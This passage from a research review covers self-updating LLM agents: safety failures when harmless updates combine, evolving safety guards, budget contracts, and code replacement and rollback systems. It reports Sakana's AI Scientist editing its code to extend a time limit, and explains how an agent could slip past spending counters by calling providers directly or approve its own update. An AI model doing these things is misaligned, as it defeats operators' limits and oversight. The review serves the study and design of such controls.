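A repair is also harder to verify than a failure. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attack proves a weakness exists, but showing that the agent has recovered requires checking every note, skill or rule through which the same influence could become active again.

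### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Two updates can each pass every safety test and still cause harm in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose rules let an authorised group use any bank account the agent knows about. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores a bank account in the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

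To find out whether updates that are safe separately cause harm together in practice, researchers combined existing methods for updating memory, prompts, skills and tools in one agent running the model Qwen3-32B. For each pair of updates, they tested the agent with neither update, with each one separately and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three cases, each update left the agent's usefulness intact, and the run's records showed that the combination caused the harm.

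| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe sets of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In all 18 unsafe sets of three, each update alone and every pair had passed. The rates vary widely because the benchmarks differ in their tasks and in how the researchers formed the pairs, so the rates do not predict how often a deployed agent would fail. But the 43 unsafe pairs show that testing updates separately can miss real hazards. The work is a preprint, and nobody has replicated it.

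Testing the whole agent after each update helps only if the test tasks happen to combine the dangerous parts. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has n stored items in each of three components, there are 3n² + n³ ways to combine two or three items from different components. With 20 items in each, that is 9,200 combinations, and one new item adds 440.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose checking combinations while the agent runs. Their monitor keeps a map of items that might interact dangerously and updates only the part affected by a change. When a task activates all the items in a mapped combination, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. In their tests, this reduced unsafe combinations to at most 1.27% of those that qualified for the experiment and required checking only 20.1% to 33.6% of actions. However, a language model selects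 which interactions to map, so it may leave out one that matters.

### Defences that learn along with the agent

A fixed set of safety rules may become inadequate as an agent gains abilities and meets new risks. SafeEvolve and SafeCoEvo, both from 2026 preprints, update the safety rules along with the agent.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, describe a loop that learns from completed tasks. It edits either the agent's safety instructions or its library of safety procedures, one component at a time. It then runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the edit only if two conditions hold:

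- The average reward, which covers both safety and usefulness, rises by at least a set margin.
- The new version does no worse on safety, harmless tasks or the quality of execution.

The loop stores each accepted edit with its supporting evidence and the information needed to reverse it. It also trains the model to use the new instructions and procedures. The loop resembles the Self-Healing Harness, with safety as one of the protected scores.

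With SafeEvolve, the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on Qwen3.5-4B fell from 2.37% to 0.79%. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 59.79% to 61.86%, which would be only two more tasks in a test of 97. The gain was much larger on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests, where the refusal rate rose from 28.98% to 83.83%.

SafeEvolve addresses harmful requests from users and hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. It keeps the agent's tools fixed, so its results don't cover the risk that an agent builds an unsafe tool or reuses a sound one in the wrong place. Its acceptance rule detects only the losses that appear in its own test tasks.

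*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent's main model unchanged and updates two outside safeguards at different speeds. After every task, it revises a set of safety instructions, memories, procedures and permissions. Less often, it retrains a guard, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe. Training penalizes the guard more for approving an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one, but it penalizes both, so the guard can't do well by blocking everything.

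Over a series of 1,024 tasks, 14.0% ended unsafely with SafeCoEvo, compared with 28.4% when the same safeguards stayed unchanged. The agent also completed more of its tasks with SafeCoEvo, 76.1% compared with 43.8%. Cheng and colleagues then froze the safeguards and tested them on 300 new tasks.

| Unsafe outcomes on new tasks | Fixed safeguards | Updated safeguards | After further guard training |
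| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate attacks (200 tasks) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| General safety (100 tasks) | 17% | 23% | 17% |
| All tasks | 19% | 7.7% | 5.7% |

The overall rate improved greatly, but only because results on the attacks improved. On the general safety tasks, the updated safeguards did worse than the fixed ones, and further training of the guard only brought them back to the same level. The difference of six cases in 100 could easily be chance, but these results provide no evidence that the updates made the agent safer on unfamiliar tasks of this kind. An acceptance rule based only on the overall rate would have missed this.

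SafeCoEvo also depends on reliable feedback. After each task, the benchmark supplies an official verdict on whether the outcome was safe. Deployed agents usually don't get such a verdict. For example, a customer who receives an improper refund is unlikely to report it as a safety failure.

### Can the loop stay safe without human review?

Nobody has shown that an agent can keep updating itself safely over many cycles without people reviewing the changes. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that runs without human intervention after it starts, including in its goals, feedback and updates. The definition doesn't require the agent to improve with each cycle.

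There is a reasonable case that such a loop could work. SafeEvolve rejects edits that fail its safety tests without a person reading them, and SafeCoEvo became safer over the series as a whole while revising its rules after every task. A developer could also apply the Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget to a safety score, which would limit the chance of ever adopting an update that lowers that score, provided the theorem's conditions hold. Human review also has weaknesses, since few people could examine a thousand updates carefully, and a reviewer would probably have approved AFlow's three attempts and a final choice.

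Chen and colleagues note that an update that passes the existing controls may still violate requirements that those controls don't cover. Repeated selection can make this problem worse, because each accepted update influences which candidates the agent proposes next. If the agent also judges its own results, as Jiang's definition allows, an update that makes it less alert to risk may also make it worse at judging later updates.

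Shao and colleagues also doubt that self-evolution will reliably preserve safety. Their deployment checklist calls for automatic safety tests before every update goes live. It requires human review of any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety constraints, and human approval for high-stakes actions. This compromise is practical, but it would not catch a change such as AFlow's, which altered neither goals nor constraints.

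The positive results don't fully answer the question, because people had already done much of the safety work. SafeCoEvo needed no approval for individual updates, but people had decided what counted as unsafe when they built its benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues also needed separate validation tasks to choose which version of the guard to keep. On these tasks, unsafe outcomes fell to 6.57% after 13 passes through the training data and then rose again. The training error stayed low, so it could not have been used on its own to decide when to stop.

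## Agent Contracts: limiting what an agent and its updates may consume

An update can pass every performance and safety test and still make an agent too expensive to run. An agent can also use up resources other than money.

| Resource | How an agent might exhaust it |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens | It rereads a growing file of notes on every turn |
| Money | It keeps paying for model calls, searches and other services |
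| Time | It waits for a tool that never responds |
| Calls | It repeats a failing request until the provider blocks it |
| Processes | It runs a script that keeps launching copies of itself |
| Storage | It saves a full copy of a model after every training step |

An update can raise both an agent's score and its resource consumption. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks, and an update makes it try each task three times and pick a correct solution if there is one. If the attempts are independent, the agent solves 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of tasks but uses three times as many tokens. The number of attempts per solved task rises by 71%, from 2 to 3.4. An acceptance rule based on the score alone would approve this update. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow adopted changes of this kind.

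A comparison between an agent and its updated version is fairer when both have the same budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which elaborate reasoning strategies often did no better than simple ones given the same amount of computation.

### Overruns on record

*Token Budgets* (Khan, preprint, June 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of LLM agents overrunning their budgets in 21 open-source projects. The cases date from 2023 to April 2026.

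Khan chose popular agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered a budget setting or had a user complaint about runaway costs. Khan then searched their public issue reports for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept 110. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, and the other 47 are mostly requests for a spending limit or maintainers' admissions that their project lacks one.

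A second person independently sorted the reports into four classes and agreed with Khan 89% of the time. However, those classes don't correspond exactly to the split that produced the figure of 63. Khan also searched specifically for failures, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are, and Khan doesn't claim it does.

The largest group of reports, 27 of the 110, involves agents that kept retrying a failed step. In one incident, Claude Code cost a user $235 in four days. The case closest to a self-update involves DSPy, a framework that can tune an agent's prompts automatically. The tuning program put training data into the prompts it built for itself, which caused a 70% overshoot.

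Ye and Tan open their paper with a much larger but less well documented figure, a $47,000 bill from late 2025 that two agents supposedly ran up by asking each other for clarification for eleven days. They cite an article on the website TechStartups, which, according to Goryachev, reported an account by Teja Kusireddy. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, describes Kusireddy as the engineer who made the incident public.

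ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, which was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the company's account is partly a sales pitch. The weekly costs in that account are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to only $25,658. Okodi attributes the rest to infrastructure and computing costs but gives no breakdown. Neither ZenML nor Okodi provides an invoice or independent confirmation, so the total is unverified. The most expensive incident in Khan's catalogue cost about $2,150.

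### The terms of a contract

Agent Contracts, which appeared in January 2026, is a framework for setting an agent's limits before it starts work. A contract has seven parts. The examples below are for an agent that reviews code changes.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input (I) | What the agent accepts | The name of a project and the number of a proposed change |
| Output (O) | The form and minimum quality of the result | A summary, a list of problems and a verdict, with at least 80% of problems correctly identified |
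| Skills (S) | The tools and knowledge the agent may use | Reading code and running tests, but not making payments |
| Resources (R) | How much of each resource it may use | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 |
| Time (T) | When the contract starts and how long it lasts | Ten minutes from activation |
| Success criteria (Φ) | Weighted conditions whose total must reach a threshold | The agent has examined every file and delivered a verdict |
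| Termination conditions (Ψ) | Events that end the contract, whether or not the work is finished | An exhausted budget, a cancellation or an error the agent can't recover from |

The resource part is a vector, a list with a separate limit for each resource. If cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i used by time t and bᵢ is its limit, the agent must satisfy

cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i.

An agent can't trade savings on one resource for overuse of another, such as spare tokens for extra web searches. Its overall utilisation is the highest share it has used of any one limit, including time. An agent that has used 30% of its tokens, half its time and 45 of its 50 calls is at 90%.

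Ye and Tan's list of common resources includes computing time but not processes or storage. A developer could add limits on both, but the operating system would have to enforce them, because a script can fill a disk without using another token.

A contract starts as "drafted" and becomes "active" when the system reserves its resources. It then ends in exactly one of four states:

- **Fulfilled:** the agent met the success criteria within its limits.
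- **Violated:** the agent reached a resource limit before succeeding.
- **Expired:** time ran out.
- **Terminated:** somebody cancelled the contract.

The definitions conflict when an agent uses exactly its full budget. The resource rule permits this use, but the contract counts as violated when cᵢ ≥ bᵢ. The conflict hardly matters for tokens. But if an agent may revise its work three times and succeeds on the third revision, its contract is both fulfilled and violated, so a developer would have to decide which rule takes priority.

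### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent can delegate part of its work to sub-agents, each with its own contract. For each resource, the sub-agents' budgets must not add up to more than the agent's own budget. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. It applies at every level, so a sub-agent can divide its share further but cannot enlarge it.

Agent Contracts recommends keeping 10% to 15% of the token budget in reserve. With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three sub-agents could each get 30,000. If one finishes after using 18,000, it returns the other 12,000 to the shared reserve, which grows from 10,000 to 22,000.

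The rule also limits how many sub-agents can run at once. If each needs at least 5,000 tokens to do anything useful, a budget of 100,000 tokens can support at most 20, however many levels of delegation there are.

Ye and Tan's rule extends naturally to updates, although they did not test agents that modify themselves. The resources used to propose, test and check a candidate, which made up most of the extra resource use in the Self-Healing Harness, should come out of the agent's own budget. Otherwise, an agent with a strict limit on its work could still use unlimited resources to improve itself. A new version should also inherit only what is left of the old version's budget, as in Zhu and Wang's ledger.

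### Advice in the prompt and limits outside it

A developer can state the remaining budget in the agent's prompt and update the figure as the agent works. The agent can then plan for the budget, for example by writing a shorter report, but nothing forces it to. Research cited by Ye and Tan on TALE, a method that uses token budgets in prompts, found that models often exceed tight budgets.

A hard limit needs a separate program that counts what the agent uses and stops it at the limit. The limit has to be outside any code the agent can edit, because the agent may try to change it. In 2024, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system that automates research, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit on its experiments instead of making them run faster.

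The agent also has to use paid services through that program. If it holds the password for a model provider's service, it can write a new tool that calls the provider directly, and the program won't count those calls.

### What the four experiments found

Ye and Tan tested contracts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In their best-known result, contracts cut token use by 90% on 70 programming problems, where one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions.

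| | No contract | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Budget information in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The 90% savings must have come from the limit on rounds, the information in the prompt or both, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The agents without a contract could work for twice as many rounds. The token limit can't have stopped any run, because the average and variance that Ye and Tan report imply that no run under contract used more than about 30,000 tokens.

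The variance was 525 times lower with contracts, which suggests that they mainly prevented a few runs with extremely high resource use. They may also have stopped agents from reaching some correct solutions. The agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

The second experiment tested dividing a budget among three agents that researched 50 topics. In all 50 trials, the agents' budgets added up to no more than the total of 100,000 tokens. This shows that the program allocated the tokens correctly, but not that every agent stayed within its budget. One agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it.

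In the third experiment, a model solved 50 logic puzzles under three contracts with different time limits and amounts of reasoning. The last column assumes that every timeout counted as a failure.

| Contract | Time limit | Reasoning | Solved | Timed out | Failed for other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent | 30 seconds | None | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Economical | 60 seconds | Low | 76% | 14% | 10% |
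| Balanced | 90 seconds | Medium | 86% | 10% | 4% |

The success rate is 16 points higher under the balanced contract than under the urgent one, and the timeout rate is 16 points lower. Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between resources and quality, but the model may have succeeded more often because it had more time to finish, not because it reasoned more.

In the fourth experiment, an agent had to write public messages for 24 simulated crises. A contract with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23%, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

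### Reserving tokens before a call

The agent that used 56,000 tokens had a hard limit, but the system checked it only after each action. This kind of monitor gets a model call's token count only when the call ends. It can block the next call, but the agent may already have exceeded its limit.

Parallel calls make the excess larger. Suppose an agent has a limit of 100,000 tokens and has used 99,999. Because the agent is still under its limit, the monitor lets it start four calls at once, each of which can use up to 8,000 tokens. If all four use the maximum, the total reaches 131,999, or 31,999 over the limit. In general, n parallel calls of up to m tokens each can exceed a limit by almost n × m.

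A system can prevent this by reserving each call's maximum tokens before the call starts and returning any it doesn't use. With one token left, the system would refuse all four calls. If the agent had 20,000 tokens left, the calls might go as follows.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent requests four calls | 80,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Calls 1 and 2 start, calls 3 and 4 wait | 80,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
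| Call 1 ends after using 5,000 | 85,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Call 2 ends after using 6,000 | 91,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Call 3 starts, call 4 waits | 91,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

The sum of used and reserved tokens never exceeds 100,000, so the agent can't go over its limit. The system has to check the free amount and make the reservation in a single step. Otherwise, it could check all four calls against the same 20,000 free tokens before reserving tokens for any of them.

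However, reservations hold back budget that the calls may not need. In the example, call 3 must wait even if it would use only 2,000 tokens. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call actually uses because it estimates cautiously from the length of the text. Counting tokens more exactly reduces the reservation to about what the call uses but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

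### Testing refusal before the call

Khan compared five existing ways of limiting agents with reservation, in which a program refuses a call if it can't reserve enough money for it. The test used a retry loop based on an incident in the catalogue, Claude Sonnet 4 and a limit of two cents. Three of the existing methods limited the number of steps or turns, and two tracked spending after each call. All five exceeded the limit in all 30 runs, while Khan's program never did.

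Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one run per method. A separate test of Khan's program provides better evidence because it covered 160 runs with two models at several levels of randomness. The program again never exceeded the limit.

A step limit does not reliably control spending, because one step can cost far more than another. In a related comparison with other models, agents with step limits spent up to 14 times the permitted amount.

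Khan also tested three agents that shared a budget and each made one call at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, but the system had estimated 31.

| Method | Shared limit | Calls allowed | Spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check the budget, then record spending after the call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Check and reserve in one step | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Divide the budget equally beforehand | 60 | 0 | 0 |
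| Divide the budget equally beforehand | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Under the first method, all three agents saw that none of the budget had been used and went ahead. The second allowed only one call, because two reservations of 31 would have exceeded the limit of 60, though two calls would have used only 46. With equal shares of 20, no agent could reserve the estimated 31 and no work got done, so a hard limit is useful only if it is large enough for the job.

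Khan's program is written in the programming language Rust, whose compiler can reject code that uses the same value twice. The program uses this feature to stop developers from accidentally copying a budget or spending from it after handing it to a sub-agent. This could also catch such mistakes in code that an agent writes for itself, provided the agent can't change or bypass the budget program.

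However, the language is not needed to keep spending within the limit. A four-line Python counter did just as well for a single agent when it used the same estimates, and Agent Contracts also stayed within the limit when Khan used its option to check the budget before each call. Khan's work gives Agent Contracts some outside support, but only for its spending limits.

### What a hard limit guarantees

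A system can guarantee that an agent never spends more than its budget by reserving the maximum cost of every call. This works only if every paid action goes through the system, no action costs more than its reservation, and the agent can't alter the limit or the spending record.

The second condition is hard to meet for reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer. Khan reports that providers charge for this text but that the usual limit on a response's length doesn't cover it. A developer would need either a separate provider-enforced limit on reasoning or a reservation large enough to include the hidden text. The guarantee also depends on accurate usage reports and stable prices.

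Even a perfect spending limit doesn't prevent harm, because an agent can delete a company's customer records with one short command that costs less than a cent. Lowering the budget may reduce the number of harmful actions an agent can take, but preventing the first one requires permissions, such as the contract's list of skills. Like the budget, these permissions must be enforced outside the agent.

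The limit can also cause damage by stopping an agent partway through a task. A shop's assistant might run out of budget after charging a customer but before placing the order. An agent that is updating itself might have changed a tool but not the code that calls it, leaving an untested version. Ending a contract releases the unused budget but does not repair unfinished work.

A developer can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for finishing or undoing a task, and by having the agent start only steps it has enough budget left to complete. For updates, it is safer to prepare and test the new version as a separate copy, so that the current version stays intact and can keep working if the budget runs out.

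## Exo and MOSS: replacing the code of a running agent and undoing the change

An update that passes its tests still has to replace the running version, and someone may need to undo it later. Exo and MOSS, two systems from 2026, handle both steps for agents that change their own code. An Exo agent revises itself in the middle of a task. MOSS collects failures from an agent's daily use and prepares a new version for the user to approve. Both papers are preprints, and nobody has replicated their results.

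### How Exo protects an agent from its own edits

An agent that edits the code it runs on can break itself so badly that it can't repair the damage, and it could also delete the records that show what went wrong. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by dividing the harness into a part the agent may change and a part it may not.

The editable part is the executor. It contains the agent's tools and prompts, the code that calls the model, the rules for which memories and past events the model sees, and the agent's procedure for improving itself. Exo's initial executor has only about 1,000 lines of code.

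The protected part holds the agent's credentials and controls its sandbox. It also keeps a history of messages, tool calls and code replacements, which the agent can add to but not alter. The agent can change its memories and files, but the protected store keeps the earlier versions. Finally, a protected program called the guardian decides whether a new executor goes into use:

1. The agent edits the executor's source files with the same tools it uses for other work.
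2. It asks the guardian to replace the running executor.
3. The guardian builds the candidate, which means turning the source files into a program that can run, and applies its checks.
4. If the candidate passes, the guardian activates it, and the task continues with the same history and sandbox. Otherwise the current executor stays.
5. The history records the request and its outcome.

Krentsel and colleagues prove that the history survives any number of edits. If every permitted operation leaves the old records intact, any sequence of them does too. The proof assumes that all changes to protected data go through the protected part, but Exo's development configuration, which gives broad write access, does not enforce this.

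By the same reasoning, every executor has whatever property the guardian checks for, at least when it goes into use. But the default guardian checks only that the code builds. Suppose an agent changes its code to shorten the model's input and save money, and the new code drops a user's instruction never to email customers. The guardian would still activate the new code because it builds without errors.

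### What a stronger guardian would add

Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a guardian could have another model inspect each edit, try the candidate in a copy of the environment, or ask a person for approval. An inspection might reveal the missing instruction, and a trial could reveal code that builds but gives wrong answers. The agent could propose extra tests, as long as it could not change the criteria for passing.

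A guardian could also apply the Two-Gate validation rule from *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, which weighs gains on failed tasks against changes on tasks the agent already does well. If the chances of error at all steps add up to at most 5%, with 95% probability the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed for each adopted update. The guardian would need a sample of real user tasks and a fixed way to score them. After adopting an update, it would also have to measure the new version's performance before judging the next candidate.

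Many developers have no such tasks. Krentsel and colleagues cite a study of agents in production in which 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark. The researchers designed Exo partly for developers in this situation, so its users are likely to lack the tests that the strongest guardians require. A sensible compromise would be to check an edit to a payment tool much more thoroughly than an edit to a report's layout, but how to match the checks to the risk remains an open question.

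### Exo's experiments

In the first experiments, Exo and two other coding agents, Codex and Pi, used the same OpenAI model to play a game based on RuneScape, an online role-playing game. After the first run, each agent repeated the combat and crafting goals on a new account, keeping what it had learned.

| Cost of model use | Exo | Codex | Pi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the top level in all combat skills | $3.71 | $7.26 | $7.95 |
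| Same goal, second run | $1.92 | $6.87 | $10.89 |
| Make a difficult piece of armour | $2.99 | $3.90 | $3.41 |
| Same goal, second run | $0.88 | $1.89 | $1.61 |
| Complete quests, per quest point | $0.28 | $0.24 | $0.21 |

Exo saved money by using code for decisions the model would otherwise have made repeatedly. During the first combat run it edited itself 16 times. One of the tools it built chose a skill to train, fought for three minutes, collected nearby resources and stopped if the character's health was low. Writing this code made Exo more expensive at first. After ten minutes it had spent $0.31, compared with $0.12 for Codex and $0.16 for Pi. It became cheaper than Codex only after 86 minutes.

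Quests differ from one another, so Exo had little chance to reuse its tools and cost more than either rival. The quest figures are averages of three runs, but the other figures each come from a single run.

Krentsel and colleagues also compared Exo with a version of the same starting agent that could not edit itself. On AppWorld, both agents learned from 50 tasks and then attempted 100 others. Both passed 96.9%, but Exo cost $0.141 per task, compared with $0.359 for the other agent. Including the learning phase, Exo's total cost was 43% lower. Exo also cut the median time for diagnosing faults in online services from 81 to 53 seconds.

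A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, made few edits and never reused the tools it had built. Its costs and pass rate on AppWorld were about the same with and without self-editing.

These results are good evidence that a capable model can make its own harness cheaper to run, but they don't test the guardian. The paper doesn't report how many candidates the guardian rejected or how many harmful ones it let through. The 100 AppWorld test tasks were also variants of the 50 scenarios the agent had learned from, so they could not show whether the agent had got worse at other kinds of work.

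### How MOSS updates an agent in daily use

In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply self-modification to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack. They argue that new instructions can't fix some faults, such as code that delivers messages to the wrong place.

MOSS regularly scans conversations for requests the assistant handled badly, and users can also report failures. The failures go into a batch, which by default closes once it holds eight. A separate coding agent then diagnoses the cause, plans a fix and writes the code, with a review of both the plan and the code.

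MOSS tests the candidate by repeating the failed tasks several times in isolated containers, which are sandboxes that package a program with everything it needs to run. It scores each attempt on four to seven criteria chosen before the work began. If the candidate fixes the batch of failures, MOSS offers it to the user, who can read the plan and the code changes before approving them. MOSS may also offer its best candidate when progress has stalled, so a request for approval doesn't mean every failure is fixed.

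Once the user approves, a program outside the agent's container restarts the agent with the new code. For up to 90 seconds, it runs four health checks every five seconds:

- The container is running.
- The agent has sent a sign of life within the last 30 seconds.
- Two separate status commands succeed.

The change becomes permanent after three successful rounds in a row. Otherwise, the program restores the last version known to work. The program has to run outside the container because an agent that has crashed or frozen cannot restore itself. Exo's guardian would also need to be able to stop a frozen executor and start another.

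Cai and colleagues evaluated MOSS on four office tasks, made up of two audits that each had a Chinese and an English version. One audit checked whether a company had resolved urgent support tickets on time, and the other traced why goods were not being restocked. After one update, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, with three attempts at each task.

MOSS used the same four tasks to develop and test the update, so the result shows that it can repair failures on those tasks but not that the repair helps on others. Scores differed even between the two versions of the restocking audit, which both started at about 0.2 but ended at 0.90 in English and 0.46 in Chinese. Only the English version reached the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75 in all three attempts.

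The update also blocked the agent from combining several look-ups in one command, which could worsen its performance on tasks where that method worked well. Cai and colleagues did not test for this. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, which shares most of its authors with MOSS, acknowledges that user approval and health checks don't prevent such losses. The MOSS evaluation also did not measure how well users judge updates, because the researchers set the system to approve the change automatically.

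### Code, memory and environment

An agent's code, memory and working environment need separate rollbacks. Exo can restore an earlier executor, memory version or sandbox snapshot without changing the other two. A snapshot may still be incomplete. With the container software Docker, for example, Exo's snapshots leave out the working memory of running programs.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists several newer systems that restore more of the environment. DeltaBox restores files and running programs, and AgentRewind also restores the text the agent was working from. But rollback is still uncommon in research on agents with lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works in this area, found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

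Suppose a shop's operator saves an assistant's code, memory and environment at 9:00 and activates a faulty update at 9:05. At 9:10, a customer asks how to cancel an order, and the new version mistakes her question for a request to cancel. It marks the order as cancelled in a spreadsheet in its sandbox, writes "this customer cancelled her order" in its memory and emails her a confirmation. The operator notices the mistake at 9:30.

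| What the operator restores | Code | False memory | Spreadsheet | Email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code only | Old version | Still there | Still wrong | Delivered |
| Memory only | Faulty version | Gone | Still wrong | Delivered |
| Environment only | Faulty version | Still there | Correct | Delivered |
| All three | Old version | Gone | Correct | Delivered |

If the operator restores only the code, the old version will read the false memory and may tell the customer that her order is cancelled. MOSS's automatic rollback restores only the code. MOSS keeps the user's memories, conversations and credentials outside the container and carries them over unchanged. This preserves what the assistant has correctly learned about the user, but also anything false that the faulty version wrote.

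Restoring the memory to its state at 9:00 removes the false note along with every correct note made since. If each note carried the number of the version that wrote it, the operator could review only the notes from the faulty version. Wei and colleagues point out that recovery must also cover caches (stored intermediate results) that came from a bad note.

A rollback can't unsend the email. The shop can send a correction, but the agent also needs a record that the first message went out. If the rollback erases that record, the agent may send the email again. In *ACRFence* (2026), restoring an agent to a point just before an irreversible action led to a duplicate action in all ten trials, and there were no duplicates in ten trials without a restore.

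Exo's permanent history still contains the email after a rollback, but the executor selects which parts of the history the model reads, so the record helps only if the executor looks it up. A more reliable method is to save the result of every completed action and return it when the restored agent tries the action again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a recovery system called Crab that does this. Blocking identical requests may not be enough, because a restored agent often words its request slightly differently, and the email or payment service then treats it as new.

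### Gradual release and the choice of health checks

A gradual release limits how many people a bad update can affect. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 requests a day and an update mishandles one in 200. If the operator sends 5% of requests to the new version, the new version receives 100 a day. The fault then has a 39% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within six days. Over those six days, it would affect about three requests, compared with 60 if the new version had handled everything.

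Cai and colleagues rejected gradual release for MOSS because each assistant is a single program tied to one user's conversations, memory and credentials. Two versions would have to share this data or keep separate copies synchronized. An operator with many assistants could still update a few users first and the rest later. Wei and colleagues recommend recording which version runs where during such a staged release, so that the operator can withdraw a faulty version everywhere.

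A release also needs checks that detect the faults that matter. MOSS's four checks establish only that the agent is running and responding, so an agent that cancels the wrong orders would pass them all. To catch this, an operator could compare the cancellation rates of the old and new versions and roll back the update if the difference exceeds a set limit. If the limit is too tight, chance variation will trigger rollbacks of good updates.

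Some faults appear only after the observation period. MOSS checks a new version for up to 90 seconds, and may stop after as little as ten if three rounds succeed. A version that leaks 10 megabytes of memory a minute would lose only 15 megabytes in 90 seconds. On a machine with 2,000 megabytes to spare, it would crash after more than three hours. Other faults depend on the date, such as an error in a monthly billing job.

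A longer observation period detects more faults, but no fixed period detects all of them, so operators need to keep monitoring and keep an old version ready. Restoring the old version gets harder with time, because the new one may have saved data in a format that the old one can't read. It is worth testing the rollback on a copy of current data before anybody needs it.

### Permissions when versions overlap or return

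A gradual release runs two versions at once, and a rollback brings an old one back. Both can give an agent more power than its operator intended. Besides two successors that each spend the same budget, Zhu and Wang describe other ways in which this can happen:

- One version may read private data and another may send messages to outsiders. By working together, they can leak the data, which neither could do alone.
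- The system crashes while replacing a version and leaves both the old and the new one active.
- An operator withdraws a version's permissions, but a successor that was offline at the time still presents its own.
- A restored version presents its original budget, although it has already spent the money.
- A candidate approves itself through a second account that it controls.

Their protocol prevents these cases with its ledger of permissions and a broker, a program that every protected action must go through. A replacement takes four steps:

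1. The ledger registers the candidate, which has no permissions yet.
2. An approver outside the candidate's control certifies it.
3. The ledger reserves what remains of the old version's permissions, and the old version can't start any new protected action.
4. In a single step, the ledger shuts off the old version and activates the new one.

Restoring an earlier version takes the same four steps, including fresh approval, even if the operator has already approved identical code.

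Each version's record also lists all its ancestors. When an operator revokes a version, the broker refuses every descendant at its next protected action, including any that were offline. A descendant can resume only with a new grant from an independent authority.

The protocol complicates gradual release, because an old version can't stay active after handing over part of its permissions. The operator would have to replace it with two new versions, one with the old code and most of the budget, and one with the new code and a small share. Zhu and Wang's prototype is stricter and never lets two active versions hold the same permission, so it couldn't run a trial in which both make payments.

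Zhu and Wang prove that the authority held by active versions, plus what earlier versions have used, never exceeds what the operator granted. They also prove that the old and new versions never hold authority at the same time during a handover, that revocation reaches every descendant, that restored code doesn't regain its old permissions, and that a candidate can't approve itself.

The proofs rest on ten assumptions. One is that nobody can return the ledger to an earlier state. If the shop's operator kept the ledger inside the environment that a rollback restores, the ledger would afterwards show money already spent as still available. Another is that the system describes each action in enough detail. If it recorded only "send email", it could not distinguish a message to a colleague from one that sends private data to a stranger.

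The protocol prevents only some duplicate actions. If an agent repeats a request with the same identification number, the broker returns the original receipt and doesn't charge again. But if a restored agent writes a new request for the same action, that request gets a new number, and the second payment or email goes through if the agent still has permission and enough budget.

The tests included 16 interruptions during a handover, and the prototype recovered from each with exactly one active version. Zhu and Wang also compared the protocol with simpler rules on their 32 planned cases. A rule that judged each version separately gave the expected answer in 29, and its errors included letting sibling versions duplicate permissions. A rule that rejected any changed version blocked all 18 violations but also all 14 legitimate updates. The full protocol got all 32 right, though Zhu and Wang had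 written the cases themselves.

A separate test used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own editing tool to make one scripted change to its public code. The broker accepted an action from the changed version and refused the old version. The test did not run the full Darwin Gödel Machine, so the protocol has not yet been tested on a long series of changes that an agent chooses for itself.
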